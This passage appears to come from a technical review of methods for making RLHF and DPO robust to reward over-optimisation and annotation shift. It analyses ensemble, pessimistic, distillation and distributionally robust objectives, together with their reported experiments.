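
The theorem assumes exact optimisation, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments to test it. Its condition for success is also hard to meet. When all the members learn from the same comparisons, a noisy label affects all of them and becomes part of r̄, so even ordinary sampling error does not fully average out. PEPO reduces this problem by training members on separate subsets of the data, but each member then has fewer labels.

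Annotation shift puts the whole difference between annotators and users into r̄. If professional cooks label every pair, every ensemble member learns to prefer terse recipes, and their scores for such recipes agree more closely as data is added. The ensemble can then be least uncertain where its scores are most wrong for home cooks.

An ensemble is more likely to help when the labelling rule is unchanged and only the selection of pairs is skewed. Suppose the better answer in the training pairs is usually also the longer one. One member might learn to reward quality and another to reward length, and they would disagree about a long, bad answer. Different random seeds may not produce this split, but developers can encourage it by training the members on data with different skews, as Fisch and colleagues did with length. If records identify the annotators, developers could also train one member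 per annotator group, so that differences between the members' scores would reflect disagreement among annotators.

### A distribution in place of a single score

The three rules may look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula. They replace a response's single score with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. An imagined adversary may swap p for a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The worst case gives an effective reward:

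r̃ = −β · log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

A large β heavily penalises changes to the distribution, so r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest reward possible under p. If p is a normal distribution with variance σ², then r̃ is the mean minus σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two can differ.

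For response A, with scores of 4, 1 and 1, the exact formula and the variance rule give:

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | −8.00 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a reward far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but still recommend the rule as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent, and the rule multiplies that error by a large number at low β.

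The derivation also shows that pessimism is a modelling choice, introduced by the adversary. Without the adversary, a Bayesian average over the same uncertainty gives β · log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean reward. For response A at β = 0.1 it is 3.89, so uncertainty would make the response more attractive.

The paper contains derivations and an illustration with an invented ten-member ensemble, but no experiments. It therefore clarifies what each rule assumes, but does not show that the formula trains better policies.

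A reward model can also produce a distribution without an ensemble. One method treats only the last layer's parameters as uncertain, which gives a mean and a variance in a single pass through the network. However, such a model has only one pretrained network, so it cannot capture the differences between pretraining runs that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The adversary can also only reweight rewards to which p already gives some probability, so if p puts all its weight on a wrong score of 3, the effective reward is 3 at every β.

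### The cost of several reward models

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that an ensemble of four reward models, each with 1.1 billion parameters, took about four times as long to train as one model and four times as long to score responses. Their faster alternative copies some of a network's layers into eight parallel "experts", trains the experts on preference data, and then averages their parameters to make one model of the original size. It takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary reward model, but no longer to score responses.

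Fu and Xue trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the results. Their best merged model won 22.0 per cent of comparisons against the mean rule and lost 17.6 per cent, with the rest tied. It won 28.3 per cent and lost 11.5 per cent against the minimum rule, and won 23.9 per cent and lost 13.7 per cent against the variance rule. A version trained with fewer active experts lost to the mean rule more often than it won.

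Both versions had their closest results against the mean, which suggests that the mean was again the strongest of the three rules. The paper gives no error bars for these comparisons. Over-optimisation still occurred with the merged model, whose gold score fell from its peak but ended well above that of an ordinary reward model.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), which Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, needs only one reward model. It starts from an ordinary reward model and then minimises

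E[ r(best of n) ] − E[ r(reference response) ] + κ · L(r)

Here "best of n" is the response that the current reward model scores highest among n samples, L(r) is the usual loss on the preference labels, and κ sets the weight of that loss. Each step lowers the scores of the responses that optimisation would select, unless the labels support those scores. The selected response changes as the reward model changes, so the procedure keeps searching for new overrated responses.

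Xu and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO on the TL;DR summaries, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare the policy's summaries with human ones. The table gives win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
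| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

PPO collapsed without a KL penalty, but the pessimistic reward model prevented this. It also let the policy move very far from the reference policy and still perform well, which supports the theoretical argument that KL divergence alone is a poor measure of over-optimisation risk. But its best win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of ordinary PPO with a penalty. DPO reached 38.8 per cent and χPO 39.2 per cent, and without repeated runs these differences are too small to rank the methods.

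Gains were larger in best-of-64 sampling, where pessimistic fine-tuning (PET) raised the win rate from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. On a film-review task in which the same model labelled the pairs and scored the results, PET with PPO scored 98.3 per cent and DPO 95.0 per cent. The main extra computation is sampling, since Xu and colleagues generated 64 responses per prompt while fine-tuning the reward model.

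PET has a single-policy guarantee for best-of-n policies, which assumes that the true reward produced the labels. If users judge differently from the original annotators, the label loss still pulls the reward model towards the annotators' preferences.

### Correcting the reward model as the policy moves

A reward model with limited capacity may be unable to fit people's preferences over all responses. Ordinary training makes it as accurate as possible on the reference policy's responses, which may leave it inaccurate on those a later policy produces. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) therefore retrain the reward model at intervals during PPO. They reuse the original labelled pairs but weight each pair's loss by w, the same product of probability ratios that importance-weighted DPO uses. After each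 retraining, they also make the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results. On TL;DR summaries, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy rose from 62.9 per cent with ordinary PPO to 73.6 per cent with two retrainings. These figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points respectively. On a chatbot task, two other policies each gained about 3 points in single runs. Total training time for the summarisation policy rose by 19 per cent, from 549 to 653 minutes.

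Much of the gain may come from changing the KL reference. In a separate single run, ordinary PPO scored 59.6 per cent, PPO with a changing reference scored 67.5 per cent, and the full method scored 71.7 per cent. The retrained reward model therefore added about 4 percentage points in that run.

The correction was also very weak in practice. Because the exact weights vary enormously between pairs, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. If training has made both responses in a pair e^50 times less likely, w is e^−100, but the weight becomes about 0.90 after this step. No reported ablation retrains the reward model with equal weights, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from the weighting.

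The method corrects only for response shift. Its derivation assumes that the probability of each label is the same before and after the policy changes, so this probability cancels out of w. In the earlier two-group example, annotators preferred response 1 with probability 0.78 and users with probability 0.42. Correcting for that difference would require multiplying the weights by 0.42/0.78, or 0.54, for records in which response 1 won, and by 0.58/0.22, or 2.6, for the others. A developer would need users' judgments to calculate these factors.

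### Uncertainty without new responses

The ensemble, PET and off-policy experiments all used best-of-n sampling or PPO. Their labels stayed fixed, but the policies generated new responses that the reward models scored. DPO does not generate and score new responses, so the reported gains may not transfer to it.

The finding about diversity in pretraining probably applies to offline alignment too, because it concerns the reward models rather than how the policy is trained. Developers can use an ensemble's conservative scores as targets in reward distillation, or build the ensemble from DPO policies, as PEPO does. But measuring the ensemble's disagreement only on the recorded preference pairs cannot stop DPO from shifting probability to responses outside the dataset.

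Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, propose a method that works entirely on recorded responses. It learns a threshold a(x) for each prompt, called the utility anchor, and trains the policy so that preferred responses have implicit rewards above it and rejected responses have rewards below it:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − a(x) ) − log σ( a(x) − r(x, y⁻) )

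Because each response is compared with the anchor rather than with another response, the method can use unpaired data.

Wang and colleagues interpret the anchor as a penalty for uncertainty. But the anchor has the same value for every response to a prompt, so subtracting it from their rewards does not change which responses the optimal policy favours. If the anchor and both rewards fall by the same amount, the loss stays the same, so the anchor does not necessarily stop probability from moving to unseen responses.

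The loss also does not make the policy more cautious when annotators disagree. With many repeated labels and a freely adjustable anchor, the best solution places one response's reward above the anchor and the other's below it, each by the log-odds of the recorded preference. The margin between the responses is then twice DPO's. In the two-group example, it would be 2.53 instead of 1.27, although most users prefer the response with the lower reward.

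The measured results were mixed. The table compares DPO with and without the anchor, using AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and the Arena-Hard win rate.

| Model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, with anchor | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.5 | 23.1 | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2 | 41.2 | 33.9 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.8 | 70.2 | 58.4 | 58.8 |

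The anchor looked more useful with SimPO when each prompt had one preferred response and three rejected ones. On Llama 3, the extra rejected responses lowered ordinary SimPO's AlpacaEval score from 50.1 to 45.7 per cent, but raised the anchored version's from 51.2 to 55.2 per cent. The anchored version also processes all four responses in one backward pass instead of three, which should reduce the compute needed for training.

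Wang and colleagues also randomly swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 40 per cent of the training pairs. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure, SimPO with the anchor scored higher than ordinary SimPO, by 1.6 points on Mistral and 1.8 points on Llama 3. On the uncorrected measure, it scored 3.7 points higher on Mistral but 2.1 points lower on Llama 3. The experiment tests only robustness to random label noise, although they describe it as a test of shifted preferences.

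## An experiment with a planted length bias in the annotations

Skewed selection of labelled pairs is harder to handle than randomly swapped labels, because the errors it causes point in the same direction. Fisch and colleagues tested this by building training sets in which shorter or longer summaries won unusually often. Their remedy, reward-model distillation, beat DPO on most of these datasets, and a version with several reward models did best when the data favoured short summaries. However, the experiment kept every label correct, and building the set of reward models required knowing in advance that length was the problem.

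### Matching a reward model's scores

Distillation starts by fitting an ordinary reward model r to the preference data. The policy then learns from the gap between two scores instead of from a label. With m as the implicit-reward margin of y₁ over y₂, the loss is

L_distill(π) = E[ ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )² ]

If an annotator compared two responses once and chose y₁, DPO would keep widening the margin m indefinitely. If a reward model trained on thousands of other pairs estimates the gap at 0.8, distillation raises m to 0.8 and lowers it if it overshoots. If the estimate is −0.3, distillation trains the policy to prefer y₂, against the recorded label.

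IPO is the special case in which every preferred response scores 1 and every rejected response scores 0. Fisch and colleagues use a set of ranked responses to show that this fixed target causes conflicts when records overlap. If y₃ is preferred to y₂ in one record and y₂ is preferred to y₁ in another, IPO puts y₃ and y₁ two units apart. Adding a record in which y₃ is preferred to y₁ is consistent with both, but it shrinks that distance to 1.33 because the target for the new pair is also 1. A reward model can avoid the conflict by scoring y₁, y₂ and y₃ as 0, 1 and 2.

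The reward model scores the training pairs once, before policy training begins, so the rest of the procedure is nearly identical to DPO. The reward model can be larger than the policy and can score unlabelled pairs.

Fisch and colleagues prove that if the training pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises the distillation loss is the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective for r. This holds because the solution's implicit rewards for any two responses differ by the same amount as their rewards under r. It is therefore the only policy with zero loss on every pair.

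However, recorded preference pairs cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so distilling on them solves only part of DPO's problem. Policy A from earlier gives the preferred response a probability of 0.5, and policy B gives it one in a million. Both make it a million times as likely as the rejected response. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, both policies have a margin of 1.38 at β = 0.1. If the reward model's gap is also 1.38, both have a distillation loss of zero. Distillation removes the incentive to widen gaps forever, but using only recorded pairs still allows probability to move to responses outside the data.

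### The forward-KL term

The pessimistic versions add a second term, the forward KL divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π). It averages log(π₀/π) over the reference policy's responses, whereas the usual penalty averages log(π/π₀) over the trained policy's. The forward divergence becomes large when the trained policy assigns very low probability to responses that the reference policy would often give.

This term can distinguish policy A from policy B. Suppose the reference policy assigns probability 0.1 to each of the two responses, and both trained policies divide their remaining probability among other responses in the same proportions as the reference policy. The forward KL divergence is then 1.4 for A and 3.5 for B. It would be higher for B if its remaining probability went to responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

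Fisch and colleagues also add the forward KL term to ordinary DPO and call the result pessimistic DPO. Apart from a constant, the forward KL divergence is a supervised fine-tuning loss on the reference policy's responses. Pessimistic DPO is therefore the objective of Liu and colleagues with the fine-tuning loss computed on those responses instead of the preferred ones.

### Several reward models, and a theorem that fails

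A single reward model may be wrong, so the full method uses a set of k plausible reward models, r₁ to r_k, and aims for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π, min over i: E_π[r_i] − E_{π₀}[r_i] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Subtracting the reference policy's average reward cancels any constant offset between reward models. A small set of reward models may contain no good approximation to the true reward, while a very large set keeps the policy near π₀ because almost any change lowers the reward under at least one model.

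Fisch and colleagues claim in their Theorem 2 that this problem can be solved without searching over policies. The developer would find the exact solution π_i for each reward model and choose the π_i with the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference policy.

A small example contradicts the theorem. It has two responses, a reference policy that gives each a probability of one half, and β = 1. One reward model scores the responses (1, 0) and the other scores them (0, 1). The exact solution for the first reward model gives the first response a probability of 0.731. Under the second reward model, this policy's average reward is 0.231 below the reference policy's, and its KL penalty is 0.111, so its worst-case value is −0.34. The exact solution for the second reward model has the same worst case by symmetry. Keeping the reference policy gives a value of 0 under both reward models, and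 no policy has a better worst case. But the reference policy is not the exact solution for either reward model, so the theorem excludes it.

The error is in a step of the proof that exchanges the maximum and the minimum. For any fixed reward model, the best policy's value is β · KL(π₀ ‖ π_i), and the proof then picks the reward model with the smallest such value. Fisch and colleagues justify the exchange by noting that the objective is linear in the reward. But the set of rewards must also be convex, as it must for the exchange that Liu and colleagues made, and a list of k separate reward models is not convex. In the example, the value is 0 before the exchange and 0.12 after it.

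The theorem does hold for a convex set. Including every weighted average of the two reward models adds one that scores both responses 0.5, and the exact solution for that model is the reference policy. A list can also satisfy the theorem if it happens to contain the average with the smallest forward KL divergence.

The loss used in training relaxes the theorem's constraint:

L(π) = min over i of L_distill(r_i, π) + γ · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

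The minimum here selects the reward model that the policy already matches best, not the one that gives it the lowest reward. All the caution must therefore come from the forward-KL term, which had a weight γ of at most 0.01 in the experiment. At γ = 0.01 in the two-response example, the loss reaches its minimum when the policy matches either reward model almost exactly, with a margin of 0.999 instead of 1, and the worst-case value is still about −0.34. The theorem therefore does not justify the ensemble method, and any justification must come from the experiment.

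### How the experiment worked

Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences in the TL;DR data, then used it to relabel every pair and to score the final summaries. Among the relabelled pairs, the longer summary won 61 per cent of the time, where "longer" means having at least 10 per cent more tokens.

They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each. The share of pairs in which annotators preferred the longer summary rose from 20 per cent in one set to 80 per cent in another, in steps of 10 points. All policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model, and the policies first learned to imitate human-written summaries. The table lists the six methods.

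| Method | What the policy learns from | Forward-KL term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Labels | No |
| IPO | Labels, with a fixed target margin | No |
| Pessimistic DPO | Labels | Yes |
| Distilled DPO | Scores from one reward model | No |
| Pessimistic distilled DPO | Scores from one reward model | Yes |
| Ensemble DPO | Scores from the best-matching of five reward models | Yes |

For the ensemble, they drew five subsets from each training set, in which the longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 per cent of the time, and trained one reward model on each. The members therefore differed in how much they favoured length. Some were trained on little data, because when the longer summary won only 20 per cent of the training pairs, it won 6,000 pairs, so the subset in which it won 80 per cent could hold at most 7,500.

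Each policy trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, or about five passes through the data. The search covered seven values of β from 0.01 to 100 for every method except IPO, which had seven settings of its own parameter.

### Results

The planted bias reduced the gain from preference training, but every method still improved on the starting policy, even on the most skewed data.

On the four datasets where the longer summary won half the time or less, all three distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and ensemble DPO generally did best. When the longer summary won 70 or 80 per cent of the time, distilled DPO with a single reward model did best, again significantly outperforming DPO and IPO. Fisch and colleagues claim no significant advantage at 60 per cent, which is close to the share in the unskewed data.

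IPO and distilled DPO both use a squared loss with a finite target, so limiting the margin can't be the only reason distillation did better. Graded scores seem to matter too. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO's implicit reward does worse than separate reward models on unfamiliar data, which may also help explain the gain.

Pessimistic DPO had no advantage over the distillation methods, so the forward-KL term alone did not provide their robustness. The term may have been too weak. In the paper's simplified analysis of one pair, pessimistic DPO stops widening the margin once the policy's implied probability that the rejected response wins falls to γ/β. At β = 1 and the largest weight used, γ = 0.01, that probability is 1 per cent and the margin is 4.6. The weight rose steadily from 0.0001 during training, so it was below 0.01 most of the time. The term did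 slow the fall in the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, but the summaries were no better than those from distillation.

A further test used Anthropic's helpfulness data without any planted skew. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, another Google model, judged the responses.

| Comparison | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting policy | 64.2 | 1.0 | 34.8 |
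| Distilled DPO against the starting policy | 65.6 | 1.0 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble DPO against the starting policy | 65.8 | 1.3 | 32.9 |
| Distilled DPO against DPO | 48.2 | 3.6 | 48.2 |
| Ensemble DPO against DPO | 49.7 | 3.4 | 46.9 |

Distilled DPO and DPO tied when compared directly. The ensemble led DPO by 2.8 points, but it would take about 5,000 comparisons for a lead that size to equal twice its standard error. At most, this test supports the claim that distillation did no harm on ordinary data.

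### Why the ensemble helped on one side only

Fisch and colleagues tracked which of the five reward models the policy matched most closely during training. When the data favoured short summaries, the closest match was often a reward model that favoured long ones, and vice versa. They suggest that the ensemble succeeded because the policy could learn from reward models that did not share the bias in its training data.

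The minimum in the loss probably explains this pattern. At the start of training every margin is zero, so each reward model's distillation loss is the average of its squared score gaps. The policy therefore moves first towards the reward model with the smallest gaps.

Suppose all the reward models give the winning summary 1 point for quality. One adds a point for being longer, one adds a point for being shorter, and one ignores length. If the shorter summary won 80 per cent of the training pairs, their initial losses are:

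| Reward model | Gap when the shorter summary won | Gap when the longer summary won | Initial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours short | 2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Ignores length | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Favours long | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

The reward model that favours length has the lowest loss because its two preferences cancel on most pairs. If the longer summary had won 80 per cent of the time, the reward model that favours brevity would have the lowest loss. In both cases the loss steers the policy towards the opposite of the bias in the data, whether or not the judge prefers that.

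The oracle in this experiment favoured longer summaries, so a bias opposite to that of the data helped when the data favoured short summaries and was unhelpful when the data favoured long ones. This fits the results, including the better performance of a single reward model at 70 and 80 per cent. It also suggests that the ensemble might have done badly on short-biased data if the oracle had favoured short summaries. Unlike the example, real training takes the minimum separately for each batch of 16 pairs, and different batches can favour different reward models.

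### What the experiment tests

The experiment changed only which labelled pairs each dataset contained. The oracle labelled every pair by the same rule it later used to score the summaries, so an accurate enough reward model could in principle have recovered that rule from any of the seven datasets. If the annotators had instead valued brevity for its own sake, distillation would have passed that preference on to the policy. The paper's abstract describes the result as robustness to distribution shift in preference annotations, which is a broader claim than the experiment tested.

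Fisch and colleagues also had information that developers often lack. They knew that length was the skewed feature and built the ensemble's reward models to disagree about it. When they instead used checkpoints from one reward model's training, which were not designed to disagree about length, they saw no gain. An ensemble split by length would probably do little about a skew in, say, formality, because every member would learn the same bias.

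A developer who did know about the length bias could try the simpler method of rebalancing the data. From the 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20 per cent of the time, they could keep all 6,000 of those wins and 4,000 of the other pairs. The longer summary would then win 60 per cent of the remaining 10,000 pairs, almost the same as in the original data. One of the ensemble's five reward models was trained on a subset with this mixture, but none of the six methods applied DPO, or distillation from a single reward model, to such a subset alone. The results therefore don't show whether the ensemble does better than rebalancing.

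Fisch and colleagues also do not state what scored the validation set they used to choose the checkpoint and β for each method and level of bias. If it was the oracle, every method benefited from information about the true reward that a developer would not have. The best β was higher on data that favoured short summaries, so the policy did better by staying closer to its starting point when the data were more misleading. One would expect this pattern from tuning on the oracle's scores, but it does not prove that they were used. Oracle tuning would help DPO as much as the other methods, so the ranking could still be fair, but it would hide how much damage the bias does when developers have to choose β and a stopping point from the skewed data alone.

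The error bars reflect variation between test examples, not between training runs. Fisch and colleagues report that pilot results were fairly stable across random seeds, but they did not investigate this widely. The main results are all oracle scores, and the oracle tends to score longer responses higher, so the results do not separate better content from greater length.

### Follow-up work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the length-bias experiment. Later work has mostly examined parts of it. The squared loss has been popular, and REBEL, which other researchers developed independently, uses the same one. Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda derive REBEL differently, by matching ratios of probabilities, in *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching*.

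The best independent evidence on length comes from *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which compared methods that all relied on one reward model, ArmoRM. DPO and SimPO, which learned from preferences based on ArmoRM's scores, showed a length bias, while REBEL, which learned from the scores directly, did not. ArmoRM's developers had trained it to counteract length bias, and the paper conjectures that converting its scores into binary preferences loses that correction. This result supports distillation from a reward model that is already good, but it does not test the harder case that Fisch and colleagues studied, in which the reward model learns from the same skewed data as DPO.

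PEPO, the ensemble of DPO policies from Barla and colleagues, can be used without knowing which feature is skewed. The table gives each method's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against the starting model, at the method's best point in training on UltraFeedback.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO + fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. These tests involved no planted bias. PEPO splits the data into equal parts without sorting it by any feature, so on a length-biased dataset every policy would learn roughly the same bias.

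*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one known bias redirects optimisation towards others, which could also happen here if only length is corrected. It also notes that one existing method for removing length bias from a trained reward model assumes that the true reward does not depend on length. That assumption would be false for this experiment's oracle, so the method could remove part of what the oracle rewards.

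## Experiments with shifted annotator mixtures and noisy labels

Distributionally robust objectives usually beat DPO by a few points when researchers train on one set of preferences and test on another. But they often beat it by almost as much when the training and test preferences match, so only part of the gain reflects robustness to shift. Random label errors do little harm as long as most labels are correct. Systematic changes are much harder to handle, because the training labels then consistently favour the wrong responses.

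### From fear to anger

Xu and colleagues, who introduced KLDPO and WDPO, changed the labelling rule itself. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on short social-media texts, and trained a second copy to score how strongly a text expresses each of five emotions. The policy wrote two completions for the opening words of each text, and a mixture of two emotion scores determined the label:

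r(y) = α · anger(y) + (1 − α) · fear(y)

Training used α = 0.1, so the labels mostly favoured fearful text. The same scorer then evaluated the trained policies at other values of α.

DPO scored higher than the robust methods, KLDPO and WDPO, when the evaluation stayed close to the training mixture. As the evaluation shifted towards anger, DPO's score fell below theirs, which stayed steady. Xu and colleagues report these results only as curves, without numerical values.

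A score that stays steady as α changes is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. If a policy's texts average A for anger and F for fear, its average score is α · A + (1 − α) · F. This is constant in α whenever A = F, which could already be true before preference training.

Suppose the starting policy scores 0.3 on both emotions, DPO moves it to 0.1 for anger and 0.8 for fear, and a robust method moves it to 0.2 and 0.6. The robust policy beats DPO once α, the weight on anger, exceeds 0.67, but the starting policy beats both once α exceeds 0.75. To show that a robust method does more than keep the policy close to its starting point, the experiment would need to compare it with the starting policy and with DPO at a larger β.

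In a second test, Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on labels from ArmoRM, mixing two of its quality scores equally. They then varied the weights from all of one score to all of the other. When the two scores were honesty and complexity, both robust methods beat DPO at both extremes. Average scores again change linearly with the weights, so a method that wins at both extremes also wins at the equal mixture used in training. The robust methods therefore had an advantage even without a shift, possibly because they overfit less during the four passes through the data.

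Their largest gains were on public benchmarks, which change the task rather than the annotators. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, KLDPO raised scores from 62 to 75 per cent for instruction following and from 3 to as much as 24 per cent for mathematics. However, Jian and Yang got 75.4 and 19.5 per cent with ordinary DPO on the same model and benchmarks. They used different training prompts, but the comparison suggests that KLDPO mainly avoided damage that a better DPO run would not have caused. Jian and Yang also ran WDPO on the 1-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 28.0 per cent across six benchmarks, against 28.3 for DPO.

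### A different dataset

Mandal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. They tested it on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two other datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. These two can differ from the training data in prompts, responses and labelling rule all at once, so the test does not isolate annotation shift. The scores are presumably the percentage of pairs in which the policy ranks the preferred response higher.

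| Radius ρ | Unified-Feedback (no shift) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

Robust training did not reduce performance on unshifted data, and its largest gain, 3.6 points, came on that data at the largest radius. This is odd for a method meant to protect against shift. At a radius of 1, the adversary can put a batch's entire weight on the record with the highest loss, so the policy learns only from that record. DPO may have learned too little in these runs, and concentrating on hard examples may have sped up its learning.

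The results also show that the radius is hard to choose. A developer with only Unified-Feedback would pick 1.0, but at that radius the score on HHH-Alignment was 4.7 points below DPO's, with a standard error of 2.6. Mandal and colleagues identify the best radius for each new dataset from its test scores, which a developer could not do before deployment.

The gains were smaller with a separate reward model. At a radius of 0.2, robust training raised the reward model's accuracy on reasoning pairs from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent, but lowered it on difficult chat pairs from 45.0 to 42.5. Robust PPO with a radius of 0.1 gained 1.2 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.7 on MT-Bench. At larger radii, it stayed within about a point of ordinary PPO.

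### Reversing the labels at a chosen rate

Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and responses fixed and changed only the labelling rule. A 7-billion-parameter reward model called Eurus supplied the probability q that annotators prefer the first response in each UltraFeedback pair. For training, they replaced it with

q_α = (1 − α) · q + α · (1 − q)

and trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the altered probabilities. The reward model and GPT-4o mini then compared the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent, with the reward model's verdict first.

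| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 / 41.7 | 27.7 / 33.3 | 23.2 / 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level on reward-model score, but at α = 0.3 both DPO and Dr. DPO scored higher than all three versions of it. On clean labels, the two smaller radii beat DPO by up to 2.8 points on reward-model score, but all three versions fell behind DPO when GPT-4o mini was the judge. The largest radius, ρ = 0.1, trailed DPO on clean labels by 2.6 points on reward-model score and 3.4 with GPT-4o mini. DPO-PRO beat both rivals on both measures only at α = 0.6, where it led DPO by at most 2.3 points.

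Noise at α = 0.3 weakens the preferences but keeps every majority, while noise at α = 0.6 reverses every majority. The formula multiplies each preference's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2α, which is 0.4 at α = 0.3 and −0.2 at α = 0.6. A preference of 0.9 therefore becomes 0.66 in the first case and 0.42 in the second.

Learning nothing is then better than learning from the labels, and DPO-PRO learns almost nothing. At α = 0.6, all the altered probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss on any such pair is lowest at a margin of zero, so moving the policy away from its starting point cannot reduce the loss. The 24.1 per cent win rate is therefore probably close to that of the untrained starting policy, which the results tables do not include. This matches the theory's prediction that robustness to a reversal prevents harm without teaching the policy what users want.

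Kim and colleagues also tried a public-health task with data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that phones mothers with health advice. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had to turn instructions, such as to prioritise young mothers, into a scoring rule for allocating a limited number of calls. GPT-4o mini supplied the preferences and judged the results.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
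| DPO | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 35.3 | 63.9 |

DPO-PRO scored 19.7 points below DPO on clean labels and 18.9 points above it on noisy ones. But its own win rate almost doubled when the labels got worse, which is hard to explain as robustness. The noise may have acted as a filter. GPT-4o mini judged each pair ten times, and at α = 0.3 only pairs on which at least nine verdicts agreed would still change a DPO-PRO policy. Large variation between runs could also explain the increase, and the table has no error bars.

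### Groups, prompts and preferences

Ramesh and colleagues introduced the earliest of these approaches, group-robust preference optimisation, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). It gives more weight to groups with high losses and needs a label for the group behind each record. Jian and Yang's TPO includes the same idea as one of three components, so they could test it separately.

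They used the emotion texts again, with labels based on 20 per cent anger and 80 per cent fear. The policy wrote eight completions per prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. Jian and Yang then tested four changes:

- Groups: a clustering algorithm sorted the texts into six groups, whose shares changed from between 3 and 40 per cent to equal. The labelling rule stayed the same.
- Prompts: a synonym replaced at most one word per prompt.
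- Preferences: the labelling rule changed to 80 per cent anger and 20 per cent fear.
- All three changes together.

The measure was the percentage of test pairs that the policy ranked correctly. The table shows TPO's gain over DPO in percentage points.

| Model | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
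| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Averaged over the four models, TPO gained 2.1 points with no shift between training and test, and 3.2 points with a shift. About two-thirds of the gain under shift was therefore unrelated to the shift itself. On the smaller Llama model, the gain was largest without a shift.

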